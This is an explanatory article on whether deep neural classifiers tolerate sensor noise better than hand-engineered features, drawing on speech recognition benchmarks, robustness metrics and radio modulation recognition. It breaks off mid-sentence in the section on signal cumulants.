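# Do deep classifiers tolerate sensor noise better than hand-engineered features?

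## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A sensor classifier is a program that assigns a measured signal to one of several classes. The signal may come from a microphone, radio receiver, accelerometer, vibration sensor, skin electrodes or camera, and the classes may be words, activities, machine faults, heart rhythms or objects. All such signals contain sensor noise, which is unwanted variation that does not depend on what the classifier is meant to recognise. A common claim is that deep neural networks, which learn their own features from data, tolerate this noise better than older classifiers that use features designed by experts.

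Suppose a wristband records acceleration while its wearer brushes their teeth or eats soup. A loose strap, the electronics and stray arm movements add noise. Software cuts the readings into short windows and classifies the activity in each one.

The older method works in two stages. First, an engineer chooses formulas in advance to compute quantities from each window of the raw signal, such as its mean, its variance and the strength of each frequency. These quantities are called hand-engineered features. Second, a classifier uses the features to make a decision. Georgiev (2017), in *Heterogeneous resource mobile sensing*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, describes sensing apps of the period as sharing this chain of sampling, feature extraction and classification. In one simple example, an app estimates the pitch of a voice, averages it over three seconds, and then applies two thresholds, reporting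 a man below 160 Hz, a woman above 190 Hz and no answer in between. More often the features go to a shallow model, which is a classifier with at most one layer of learned processing between its input features and its decision. This is usually logistic regression, a support vector machine or a random forest. Training adjusts the classifier but does not change the formulas.

The newer method passes the raw readings to a deep model, a neural network with several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Training adjusts the weights until the network makes few errors on labelled examples, sometimes after a preliminary stage on unlabelled ones. The trained network's intermediate outputs are called learned features. Some engineers build a hybrid model, which receives both learned and hand-engineered features.

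### The claim around 2015

Lane and Georgiev (2015) state the claim as a conditional in *Can Deep Learning Revolutionize Mobile Sensing?*, a paper for a workshop on mobile computing. Deep learning had just brought large gains in speech and object recognition, and phone sensors seemed to pose similar modelling problems. If it could make inference from those sensors "significantly more robust and efficient", it would "revolutionize the field". The paper offers only preliminary answers, from a small network running on a phone. According to MIT Technology Review's *Deep Learning Squeezed onto a Phone*, the network was 10 percent more accurate than other methods at recognising activities from a wrist accelerometer, and about as accurate at recognising speakers and emotions from recorded speech. Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean greater tolerance of noise.

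Later that year, Lane, Georgiev and Qendro made the claim about noise explicit. They reported that *DeepEar* (2015), an audio system of coupled deep networks with 2.3 million adjustable parameters, withstood background noise significantly better than the conventional methods on phones. In *DeepSense*, Yao (2016) gave a reason to expect this: a designer needs extensive experiments to find features that hold up across different noise patterns and users. A network can in principle do that search during training.

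*Deep Learning vs. Traditional Computer Vision* (O'Mahony, Campbell et al., 2019) makes the reasonable counterargument that learned features are specific to their training data and will probably work badly on images unlike it, whereas a general-purpose formula behaves the same way on any image. An engineer can also inspect the formula and judge where it will fail. Both arguments can be right, because the argument for learned features concerns noise that the designer didn't foresee, while this one concerns noise missing from the training data.

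### How a filter recovers a weak signal

Engineers measure noise against the signal it disturbs. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power, and they usually give it in decibels (dB):

SNR in dB = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the signal and the noise have equal power. Each increase of 10 dB multiplies the ratio by ten, so at 20 dB the signal has a hundred times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the signal. A change of 3 dB is roughly a factor of two. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so at 20 dB the noise still has about a tenth of the signal's amplitude.

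Classifiers can work well below 0 dB because they receive many samples at once. In *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) write a received radio signal in its simplest form as r(t) = c·s(t) + n(t), where s is the transmitted signal, c a constant gain and n the noise, and they cut their recordings into windows of 128 samples. If the signal in such a window is a constant level *a*, with independent noise of power σ² on every sample, averaging the 128 samples leaves the signal at *a* but partly cancels the noise. The sum of the noise terms has power 128σ², and dividing the sum by 128 divides its power by 128², which leaves σ²/128. This is a reduction of 21 dB, so a signal at −10 dB, too weak to pick out by eye in the raw samples, rises to +11 dB.

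Plain averaging would cancel out a signal that swings above and below zero, so a matched filter multiplies each sample by the signal's expected value at that instant and then adds up the products. The gain is again 21 dB, provided the template of expected values has the right shape and lines up with the signal in time. The gain also depends on the noise. If neighbouring noise samples rise and fall together, they cancel less, and if all 128 carried the same error, averaging would remove none of it.

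*Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks* (Yan, Avagyan and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for one known signal in independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, comparing a matched filter's output with a threshold misses the fewest signals of any decision rule for any permitted rate of false alarms. This guarantee doesn't hold when the signal could be any member of a family, or when the noise is non-Gaussian, unknown or changing.

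A designer who knows the signal's shape can write the template down, and a network can learn one through training. *Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified* (Stanković and Mandic, 2021) explains the convolutional network, a common kind of deep model, in terms of such templates. The network slides short filters along the signal and computes the weighted sum at every position, so each filter responds to one small shape wherever it occurs. O'Shea and colleagues expected such networks to do well at low SNR for this reason. However, their first-layer filters were only three samples long, which limits the gain from that layer to 4.8 dB. Any gain close to the full 21 dB has to come from later layers that combine evidence across the window.

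Training can also improve on a designer's template. Yan and colleagues built a network that reproduces a bank of matched filters exactly, then trained it further. Their trained networks beat matched filtering at false-alarm rates above 0.005 percent on noise from the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors with artificial signals added. Learning should therefore help most where the expert's knowledge of signal or noise is incomplete, and add little where the template is already right.

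### Two meanings of "more robust"

Suppose noise lowers the accuracy of one hypothetical classifier, A, from 95% to 80%, and that of another, B, from 85% to 78%. A is more accurate at both noise levels, but B loses only 7 points, compared with 15 for A. People use "more robust" to mean either higher accuracy under noise or a smaller loss of accuracy, so researchers can choose the meaning that favors their model.

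Formal measures can also disagree about which classifier tolerates noise better. *How Noisy Data Affects Geometric Semantic Genetic Programming* (2017) describes two. Relative loss of accuracy divides the drop in accuracy by the starting accuracy, which gives 0.16 for A and 0.08 for B, so B does better. Equalized loss of accuracy divides the error rate under noise by the starting accuracy, which gives 0.21 for A and 0.26 for B, so A does better. Even a classifier that always returns the same label scores perfectly on the relative measure, because noise in the input doesn't change its accuracy.

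*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines a separate metric for each meaning. Corruption error adds up a classifier's errors over five severities of a corruption and divides by the same sum for a reference network. Relative corruption error is calculated the same way after subtracting each network's error on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that a model can lose less accuracy under corruption than its rival and still make more mistakes, as B does.

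Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates out a further quantity, the share of inputs on which noise leaves the classifier's answer unchanged, whether or not that answer was right. With two equally common classes, and noise that flips right and wrong answers equally often, Liu's formula for unbiased classifiers reads:

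accuracy under noise = A × S + (1 − A) × (1 − S)

Here A is clean accuracy and S is the share of unchanged answers. The second term counts wrong answers that the noise happens to correct. If the invented models meet those conditions, S is about 83% for model A and 90% for model B, so B keeps more of its answers under noise but is still less accurate. Liu adds that writers often confuse such definitions, and that some apparently contradictory published claims are compatible once the definitions are clear.

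For an engineer choosing a classifier for a known level of noise, A is the better choice because it is more accurate at that level. The size of the drop in accuracy matters when conditions may turn out worse than those of the test. B's accuracy declines less, so B could overtake A at the next step down in SNR, though two data points cannot establish that. A curve of accuracy against SNR is much more informative. It also shows how many more decibels of noise one model can tolerate than the other before falling to the same accuracy. The differences vanish at very high noise levels, because enough noise can bury any signal. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) notes that heavy noise or blur can make images unrecognisable even to people, and lists how much weight to give clean accuracy among the questions that existing definitions of robustness leave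 open.

Where classes differ greatly in size, researchers often replace accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a classifier's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it detects). They still have to choose whether to compare classifiers by their scores on noisy data or by how much their scores drop when noise is added.

### What changes along with the model

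An experiment that compares a "deep" system with a "traditional" one usually changes several things at once. The features and the depth of the classifier differ, and the claim is only about these two. But the noise in the training data may also differ, and the result depends on the noise in the test data as well.

Georgiev tested the effects of features and depth separately on four audio tasks. One set of features consisted of standard speech coefficients, which experts modelled on human hearing. The other, much cruder set consisted of the energy in 24 frequency bands, reduced to seven summary statistics per band, such as the mean and the maximum. Georgiev tested each set with both a Gaussian mixture model, which describes every class as a blend of bell curves and counts here as shallow, and a network with three hidden layers of 512 units. The entries are accuracies.

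| Task | Shallow, speech coefficients | Shallow, band summaries | Deep, speech coefficients | Deep, band summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 106 speakers | 82.5% | 80.1% | 84.7% | 85.8% |
| Emotion in a voice | 70.9% | 66.5% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| Stress in a voice | 71.0% | 67.2% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Which of 19 surroundings | 74.1% | 63.3% | 66.4% | 85.2% |

On emotion and stress, the deep network beat the shallow model by 9 to 15 points with either set of features. On recognising surroundings, such as a street or a café, it did 8 points worse than the shallow model with the speech coefficients and 22 points better with the band summaries. Anyone who compared only the traditional pairing (74.1%) with the best deep one (85.2%) would have credited depth with a gain that depended on the features.

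The table is limited evidence for the claim because formulas produced both sets of features, so it tests depth but not features learned from raw sound. Georgiev aimed to study robustness in noisy environments, but this comparison used training and test recordings from the same collections and did not vary the amount of noise. O'Shea and colleagues tested the claim more fully with radio signals. They ran shallow models and a deep network on the same expert features, ran convolutional networks on the raw signal, and plotted accuracy against SNR for each.

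Training data can skew a comparison just as easily. *DeepEar* used a large training set that included unlabelled audio from 168 place visits. If the conventional systems weren't trained on similar data, part of the advantage may come from the data rather than the model. Engineers can give a shallow model the same help through multi-condition training, which uses examples recorded in, or mixed with, many kinds and levels of noise, so a fair test uses it for both deep and shallow models or for neither.

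### Four kinds of test

Matched noise is test noise of a kind that was also present in the training data. It is the mildest test, and a flexible model trained on plenty of examples should do well on it, because training favors filters that suppress that noise.

Unseen noise is noise of a kind that was absent from training. A network that learned to suppress a steady hiss may have no defence against clicks, and training a model to resist one kind of noise can even make it less robust to another. Liu gives examples of such "incompatible noise" from quantum classifiers. An expert's formula can also fail on clicks if the expert never considered them.

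Distribution shift is any systematic difference between the training data and the data a classifier receives in use. New noise is one example, but the signal itself can also change, as when another person brushes their teeth with a different rhythm or another phone's microphone is more sensitive to different frequencies. Filtering out random variation doesn't help when the signal no longer matches the template. Experimenters test for this by keeping all data from some users, devices or places out of the training set, because a random split of one collection puts the same people in both the training and test sets.

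An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to cause an error. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) distinguishes resistance to such worst cases from resistance to randomly distributed corruption, and notes that only random tests are suitable for estimating how often a system will fail in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich make the same distinction, defining corruption robustness as an average over corruptions and adversarial robustness as a minimum over all small perturbations. A high average does not guarantee a high minimum, because an attacker can shape the perturbation to add up in the filter's sum just as the signal does.

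## Speech and everyday sound in background noise

Speech recognition is an unusually well-controlled test of the claim because, around 2012, researchers took recognisers that engineers had refined for decades and replaced one component with a deep network, keeping most of the rest. They also tested on shared collections of recordings, so their results are easier to compare than those of separate phone apps.

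### From sound to features to words

A recogniser of that period cuts the recording into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long, and measures the power of each frame at every frequency. A mel filterbank adds up this power in a few dozen overlapping bands. Their spacing follows the mel scale, which psychologists fitted to the way people judge pitch:

mel(f) = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

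Here f is the frequency in hertz. The scale rises by 133 mels between 100 and 200 Hz but by only 24 between 4,000 and 4,100 Hz, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. The log-mel features are the logarithms of the energy in each band.

Computing mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) takes one more step, a cosine transform that turns the log energies into numbers describing the broad shape of the spectrum. The designer usually keeps the first 13. Both feature sets are hand-engineered, but the log-mel set discards less information and leaves more of the feature extraction to the classifier.

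The acoustic model then scores each frame against a few thousand speech states, each of them a short piece of a speech sound in a particular context. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, describe how most systems of the time divided the labour. A hidden Markov model strings the states into words and allows for fast and slow speech. A Gaussian mixture model measures how well each state fits the frame, using a weighted sum of bell curves:

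p(x | state) = Σₖ wₖ · N(x; μₖ, σₖ²)

In this formula x is the list of feature values, N is a bell curve with mean μₖ and variance σₖ², and wₖ is its weight. These bell curves treat the features as independent, but the energies of neighbouring mel bands rise and fall together. Mixture models work better with MFCCs because the cosine transform removes much of that correlation. A deep network doesn't need the features to be independent. It takes in several frames at once and returns a probability for every state.

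Noise power adds to speech power in each band. If the speech in a band is 20 dB stronger than the noise, the noise raises the band's level by only 0.04 dB. At equal power, it adds 3 dB. If the speech is 10 dB weaker, the level rises by 10.4 dB and mostly reflects the noise. In log-mel features, this error stays in the bands where the noise is strong, but each MFCC is a weighted sum over all the bands, so noise in a few of them alters every coefficient.

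### The test on Aurora 4

*An Investigation of Deep Neural Networks for Noise Robust Speech Recognition* (Seltzer, Yu and Wang, 2013) was the first evaluation of such networks under noise. It used Aurora 4, a collection of sentences read aloud from the Wall Street Journal, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The training set has 7,137 utterances from 83 speakers. Half were recorded with a close-talking microphone, and the rest were each recorded with one of 18 other microphones. A quarter of the utterances are clean, and the others were each mixed with one of six noises (car, street traffic, train station, airport, restaurant or the babble of many voices) at an SNR between 10 and 20 dB.

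The test set has 330 utterances, each in 14 versions, with and without noise and with different microphones. It uses the same six noise types as the training set, at signal-to-noise ratios of 5 to 15 dB, which are 5 dB lower on average than in training.

Researchers score recognisers by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The mixture model's word error rate averaged 23.0% over the 14 versions. A deep network using the same MFCCs averaged 15.3%, and the same kind of network using log-mel features averaged 13.8%. So 7.7 points of the 9.2-percentage-point improvement came from changing the model while keeping the features, and only 1.5 came from giving the network less processed input.

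With the main microphone, noise raised the mixture model's error from 12.5% to 18.3% and that of the network on MFCCs from 5.7% to 10.4%. The network was still more accurate in noise, but its error rose by a larger proportion, about 82% compared with 46% for the mixture model.

| Model | Clean | Noisy | Points added | Noisy error ÷ clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model on MFCCs | 12.5% | 18.3% | 5.8 | 1.46 |
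| Deep network on MFCCs | 5.7% | 10.4% | 4.7 | 1.82 |

Noise added fewer errors for the network than for the mixture model, but it increased the network's error rate by a larger factor. The mixture model's factor was smaller mostly because it made so many errors in quiet, more than the network made in noise. It would therefore be misleading to call the network more fragile because of its larger factor.

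Mixture models with noise compensation were stronger than this baseline. Speech engineers had spent years on this method, in which software estimates the noise in each recording, then uses a formula for how noise adds to speech to shift every bell curve to where it would lie in that noise. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper from the same year by Yu, Seltzer and colleagues, compared a plain network with seven hidden layers to the best published systems of this kind. All had the same training set, and the entries are word error rates.

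| System | Clean | Noise | Other microphones | Noise and other microphones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model, no compensation | 14.3% | 17.9% | 20.2% | 31.3% | 23.6% |
| Mixture model, best compensation for noise and speaker | 5.6% | 11.0% | 8.8% | 17.8% | 13.4% |
| Deep network | 5.6% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 20.0% | 13.4% |

The two better systems have the same average error and the same 5.6% error on clean speech, so the two meanings of robustness agree here. Noise alone raises the network's error by 3.2 points and the compensated mixture model's by 5.4. When the microphone changes as well, the mixture model's error is 2.2 points lower than the network's. The network was much simpler to run because it needed only one pass over the recording, while the compensated systems needed several to adapt.

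Seltzer and colleagues then improved the network with noise-aware training, an idea borrowed from expert-designed methods. It gives the network an estimate of the background noise as an extra input and lets it learn how to use it. They combined this with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. The average error fell to 12.4%, a 7.5% relative reduction from the best earlier result.

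### Why deeper layers vary less

Yu and colleagues offer an explanation for the network's tolerance. Suppose noise changes the input of one layer by a small amount δ. The change in the layer's output is then approximately

δ′ ≈ D · Wᵀ · δ

where W holds the layer's weights and D is a diagonal matrix with one entry for each unit. In their networks every unit's output v lies between 0 and 1, and its entry in D is v(1 − v). That product is at most 0.25, and it is close to zero when the unit is almost fully off or on, as many units are. The weights are small too. In a network with six hidden layers of 2,048 units, 98% of the weights beyond the input layer were smaller than 0.5 in size.

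Multiplying a change by D · Wᵀ therefore tends to shrink it. On held-out speech, Yu and colleagues found that the size of this matrix averaged below one in every layer, so a small disturbance shrinks as it passes up through the layers.

Shrinking every difference would be useless, since it would erase the differences between words. The maximum they measured was above one, and they note that it has to be, because the network must enlarge differences near the boundary between two classes.

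Depth also helped on speech without added noise. On recorded telephone conversations, a network with a single hidden layer of 2,048 units had an error rate of 24.2%, slightly worse than the mixture model's 23.6%. Three layers lowered the error rate to 18.4% and seven to 17.1%, after which the gains almost stopped. Widening the single layer to 16,000 units lowered it only to 22.1%, so the advantage came from stacking layers rather than from simply using a neural network or making it larger.

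The same pattern holds for differences between speakers. Engineers had long corrected for the length of a speaker's vocal tract by stretching or squeezing the frequency axis. This correction removed 9% of the mixture model's errors and 7% of the shallow network's, but only 2% of the deep network's, apparently because the deep network had already learned most of what the correction does.

Yu and colleagues found that a network's tolerance did not extend beyond the conditions in its training data. They trained it on voice searches sampled at 16 kHz, which captures frequencies up to 8 kHz, and then tested it on the same kind of speech sampled at 8 kHz, which loses everything above 4 kHz. People would have little trouble with this, since telephones have always removed these frequencies, but the network's error rose from 27.5% to 53.5%. When part of the training data was also sampled at 8 kHz,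 the error on 8 kHz speech fell to 29.3%, while the error on 16 kHz speech rose only slightly, to 28.3%.

### What training on noisy speech contributes

The Aurora 4 networks were trained on speech containing all six noises. When Yu and colleagues trained the network on clean speech only, its average error rose from 13.4% to 30.6%, which is worse than the 23.6% of the uncompensated mixture model trained on noisy data. On this task, the choice of training data mattered more than the choice between a deep and a shallow model. Yu and colleagues give no figure for a mixture model trained on clean speech, so the experiment doesn't show which model's error increases more with noise that was absent from training.

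Multi-condition training needs little equipment. For speech of power pₛ and a chosen SNR, the engineer scales a noise recording to the power

pₙ = pₛ / 10^(SNR/10)

and adds it to the speech, while the transcript stays the same. The network meets the same words under many noises, and reduces its training error by relying on whatever the versions have in common.

Better noise tolerance can come with lower accuracy in quiet conditions. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) reports results for Whisper, OpenAI's family of open speech recognisers, after further training on Javanese. These are the word error rates of the smallest model. They exceed 100% where the model wrote many words that nobody had spoken.

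| Further training on | −10 dB | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB | 20 dB | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 148.9% | 101.5% | 84.0% | 72.2% | 63.2% | 60.4% |
| Noisy speech | 108.6% | 90.9% | 80.0% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 65.1% |

The lines cross between 5 and 10 dB. None of these transcripts would be very useful, and larger versions of Whisper degraded less, but the table shows why testing at a single noise level isn't enough to rank two training methods.

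Speech recognisers are still vulnerable to new kinds of noise. Shah and Raj (2024), in *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, argue that varied training data protects recognisers against the noises it contains, but gives limited protection against unseen noises and almost none against deliberate attacks. They see this as a reason to revisit acoustic features, which most recent work has kept simple.

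### Features modelled on the ear

Several groups had already tried that on Aurora 4. In *Evaluating robust features on deep neural networks for speech recognition*, Mitra, Wang and colleagues (2014) found that both ordinary and convolutional deep networks performed better with features the team had designed to resist noise than with log-mel features. The vocal-tract correction also improved results with these features. Expert-designed features therefore remained useful after a network replaced the mixture model.

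Castro Martinez and Schädler (2016), in *Why do ASR Systems Despite Neural Nets Still Depend on Robust Features*, asked how much data a network needs to make up for a missing stage of expert processing. They trained a network on the output of successive stages of the usual pipeline, using different fractions of the Aurora 4 training set. With 75% of the training data, the network trained on ordinary spectrograms, which record power at each time and frequency, beat MFCCs. With all the data, it did almost as well from spectrograms as from log-mel features, so it could learn a fair substitute for the mel filterbank.

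It could not make up for the lack of auditory Gabor features, which beat every other representation with only 40% of the training data. A Gabor filter is a small patch of ripples that slides over the log-mel spectrogram and responds wherever the sound has a similar ripple. Neurons in the auditory cortex of mammals respond to such patterns. Some filters detect rapid changes in loudness, some detect slow changes, and others detect peaks that drift in pitch.

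A convolutional network can in principle learn filters of the same form, so the result reflects the amount of training data more than a permanent limit. Aurora 4 has only a few thousand training sentences, which is tiny by current standards, and with an expert's formula the network doesn't have to learn from them how the ear processes sound.

Castro Martinez, Mallidi and Meyer (2017), in *On the Relevance of Auditory-Based Gabor Features for Deep Learning*, looked for the source of the advantage. They split 59 Gabor filters into three groups by the speed of the changes they respond to, and fed each group's output to a network with six hidden layers. The table lists word error rates. Its other two collections are CHiME 2, which contains speech in a living room at controlled noise levels, and CHiME 3, which contains speech in places such as cafés and public transport.

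| Test | Log-mel | All Gabor filters | Fast Gabor filters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora 4, clean, main microphone | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Aurora 4, noisy, main microphone | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| Aurora 4, noisy, other microphones | 22.2% | 19.2% | 15.4% |
| CHiME 3, real recordings | 36.0% | 40.1% | 21.0% |
| CHiME 2, 9 dB | 4.8% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| CHiME 2, 0 dB | 12.6% | 12.3% | 10.7% |
| CHiME 2, −6 dB | 26.0% | 20.3% | 19.9% |

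The fast filters, which respond to changes occurring about 16 and 25 times a second, performed best in every test. At −6 dB in the living room, their error was 19.9%. Log-mel features reach the same error at about −3.3 dB, estimated by interpolation, so the fast filters tolerated nearly 3 dB more noise.

The full filterbank is weaker evidence for the value of expertise. It lost to plain log-mel features on the real recordings and at 9 dB because it included slow filters that did harm. Earlier research on hearing had suggested that slow changes, around 4 a second, carry the most useful information, and that changes above 16 a second could even make recognition worse. Experts supplied a good family of formulas, but researchers had to experiment with a network to find the useful ones.

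Part of the difference may also come from the size of the network's input, which is unrelated to hearing. When Castro Martinez and colleagues padded the fast features with an equal number of zeros, the average error on Aurora 4 rose from 9.7% to 10.8%. The zeros contain no information, so the larger input alone made this network harder to train. Adding the slow filters raised the error further, to 13.1%.

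### Everyday sound on phones and under water

*DeepEar* extended the argument from spoken words to the sounds around a phone. Bhattacharya (2016), a collaborator of the group, describes the comparison in a set of slides, *Enabling Efficient Deep Learning Inference on Mobile Devices*. The system had four tasks: identifying one of 23 speakers, recognising five emotional states, detecting stress, and telling music, traffic and voices from other surroundings. It was compared with four published phone systems, each with features and a classifier for its own task. DeepEar used one network design for all four tasks, with MFCCs or filterbank energies as input.

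The group mixed labelled recordings with background sound at different intensities, pre-trained the networks on unlabelled audio and then adjusted them on the labelled mixtures. The resulting system beat the specialist systems on all four tasks and over a wide range of background noise levels. The background sound came from 50 places, in a collection that also supplied training data, so the result is good evidence about the ordinary noise of bedrooms, cars and cafés, but weaker evidence about sounds unlike any in the collection.

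The design used 6% of a phone's battery a day on a low-power audio chip, little enough for continuous use. Georgiev, Bhattacharya and Lane (2017) later had the four tasks share layers, with only statistical summaries of the filterbank energies as input. Accuracy stayed similar, while running time, energy use and memory fell by a factor of about 2.1. Even on phones, the deep models still relied on a simple expert-designed formula to process the audio first.

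Yang and Chen (2017), in *Performance comparison of two types of auditory perceptual features*, separate the effect of the classifier from that of its features more clearly, using underwater sounds from nine types of target and four types of noise. They found that a support vector machine gave better results in good conditions, but a deep network was less sensitive to noise. Training on noisy sounds reduced the sensitivity further. Features from a model of the auditory system were more robust to rising noise than features based on basic attributes of what people hear, although both did well without noise.

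### Cleaning the sound before recognition

Removing the noise first helped mixture models trained on clean speech, but Seltzer and colleagues found that it made their network perform worse on the noisy test sets. If a recording lacks information about the words, a denoiser can't add it. It can only make the information that is there easier to use, and it may remove some speech along with the noise. A network that has learned from noisy speech gets little benefit from this processing, and still loses any speech the denoiser removes.

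The finding has held up with far larger models. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) added background noise, short bursts such as beeps and slamming doors, or white noise, each at three levels, to 500 recordings of mock medical consultations. They tested Whisper, NVIDIA's Parakeet, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and the medical recogniser Parrotlet-a on the recordings, with and without first applying a neural denoiser. Denoising increased the error in all 40 combinations of model and condition, by between 1.1 and 46.6 points. With background noise at 10 dB, it raised Whisper's error from 8.8% to 25.8%. Even on the original recordings, it raised each model's error by between 1.3 and 3.2 points.

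They tried only one denoiser, which was trained to make speech sound better to people. Other methods have given similar results. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), Parakeet, Whisper and human listeners all recognised more words in the noisy recordings than in any of the enhanced versions. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) found that separating speech from other sounds with the SAM-Audio model could also make Whisper's transcripts worse in Bengali and English.

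A component that only detects when someone is speaking can do similar damage. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) ran Whisper on whispered English and measured an error of 10.1%. The error rose to 51.4% when they put a voice activity detector in front of it, which discarded whatever it classified as silence. The detector and the denoisers do damage because they remove parts of the signal that the recogniser could have used. They are all neural networks, so the damage doesn't come from a badly hand-engineered formula.

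### Recognisers in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests compare deep recognisers with one another, so they show how much deep models have improved but not how a modern shallow model would perform. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of varied recordings, many of them noisy. Whisper's network has more than a billion parameters, but its input is still a log-mel spectrogram, computed with the old filterbank.

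*Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025), NVIDIA's report on two of its models, includes a full curve. The researchers added music and other noises to clearly read English audiobooks.

| Word error rate at | 100 dB | 25 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet, 0.6 billion parameters | 1.92% | 1.96% | 2.15% | 2.62% | 4.82% | 12.21% |
| Canary, 1 billion parameters | 2.18% | 2.01% | 2.29% | 2.80% | 5.08% | 19.38% |

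Noise with a tenth of the speech's power makes almost no difference to either model. Canary does slightly better at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB than at 100 dB, probably because much of its training speech had some noise in it. The two models perform similarly down to 0 dB, but at −5 dB Parakeet, the smaller model, makes far fewer errors. Its error rate there is 12.21%, which Canary reaches at about −2.5 dB by interpolation, so Parakeet tolerates about 2.5 dB more noise at that error rate. Size is not the only possible cause, because the models also differ in their decoders and training, and Canary translates as well as transcribes.

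The kind of noise matters as much as its power. White noise spreads its power over all frequencies and never pauses, whereas music and most everyday sounds leave gaps in which some speech remains audible. In *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), a paper on making Whisper faster, white noise at 0 dB raised the error of unmodified Whisper-Small from 4.7% to 27.7%, and that of the much larger Large-v3 from 4.2% to 15.3%. The larger model was more robust in both senses here, since its error rose by fewer percentage points and by a smaller ratio.

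Good recognisers now match or exceed people on some noisy speech. Parakeet and Whisper outperformed the human annotators in every setting of *Too Good to Be True*. The researchers set negative accuracy scores to zero because Whisper occasionally wrote more wrong words than the recording contained. This limits the penalty for its worst failures, so the comparison somewhat favours Whisper.

Such failures are more common in general audio-language models, which answer questions about sound as well as transcribing it. *RSA-Bench* (2026) tests these models with up to four sources of added noise. In one scene, Qwen3-Omni's error rate was 1.7% with no added noise, 5.7% with one source, 48.4% with two and 557% with four, or more than five errors for every word spoken. StepAudio2's rose from 3.9% with no added noise to 66.7% with four sources. Neither model's transcript would be usable with four sources,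 but a user would at least notice Qwen3-Omni's failure.

Rankings in quiet can therefore also mislead at much milder noise levels. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), Gemini classified the sentiment of spoken sentences with 90.4% accuracy in quiet, 2 points higher than a pipeline in which Whisper transcribed the speech and a language model read the text. With babble at 0 dB, Gemini fell to 80.2% and the pipeline only to 85.8%. *Pisets* (2026) reports a similar reversal between Whisper-Large-V3 and a fine-tuned version. The original had the lower error with quiet noise (9.3% against 12.0%) but the higher error at 1 dB (24.1% against 21.2%).

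Specialised training doesn't always involve such a trade-off. On Chondhekar and colleagues' medical recordings, Parrotlet-a had the lowest error in every condition. With background noise at 10 dB, its error was 4.2%, compared with 7.3% for Gemini, 8.8% for Whisper and 10.9% for Parakeet. The researchers' own company built Parrotlet-a for Indian medical English by joining Whisper's audio layers to a medical language model. It was also the best without added noise, so training on the accent and drug names may explain much of its lead.

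Systems that cope with a noisy room can still fail when the speech itself changes. Whispering removes the vibration of the vocal cords, which gives ordinary speech much of its structure. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven current services and open models in October and November 2026. On one reader's normal speech in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe had an error of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 7.3%. On whispered messages from the same reader, Zoom's error was 34.7%, mostly from missing words, and OpenAI's was 8.8%. In a public collection of 107 speakers, four of the systems lost between 7% and 31% of whispered words, while six others lost less than 2%.

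## Radio signals close to the noise floor

Radio engineers can generate realistic test signals on a computer because a transmitter builds its signal by an exact procedure. They can therefore vary the noise and hold everything else fixed, or do the reverse, which is hard to do with speech. Many of their experiments test modulation recognition.

A transmitter sends data by altering a carrier, a steady wave at a fixed frequency. The scheme for altering it is called modulation. Phase-shift keying changes the wave's phase, using two phases in BPSK, four in QPSK and eight in 8PSK. Quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM) changes phase and amplitude together, and the number in 16QAM, 64QAM or 256QAM is the number of combinations it uses. Each phase or combination sent is one symbol. A modulation recogniser has to identify the scheme from a noisy stretch of signal, without help from the transmitter.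 Radios that share frequencies can use this to learn who else is transmitting, and intelligence services apply it to intercepted signals.

The transmitted wave has the form

s(t) = I(t) · cos(2πft) − Q(t) · sin(2πft)

where f is the carrier frequency, I the in-phase part and Q the quadrature part. A receiver removes the carrier and records pairs of I and Q values, which engineers treat as one complex number, I + iQ. Its length is the amplitude of the wave and its angle is the phase. Plotted on a plane, a clean QPSK signal forms four points, and noise spreads each point into a cloud. These pairs are the raw samples that a deep network receives.

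### Features from powers of the signal

Experts tell the schemes apart by raising the samples to successive powers and averaging the results for each power. These averages are called moments, and the first power with a non-zero average equals the number of phases. The symbols of BPSK are 1 and −1, which average to zero, but their squares are all 1. QPSK has the symbols 1, i, −1 and −i. Their squares are 1 and −1, which also average to zero, but their fourth powers are all 1. For 8PSK, the average is zero until the eighth power.

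QAM schemes are harder to separate because they differ mainly in how often each amplitude occurs. With signal power scaled to 1, the average fourth power of the amplitude is 1.32 for 16QAM, 1.38 for 64QAM and 1.40 for 256QAM. A small error in the measured power can hide these differences.

Noise has moments of its own, so experts often combine moments into cumulants. For a real-valued signal x with mean zero, the fourth-order cumulant is

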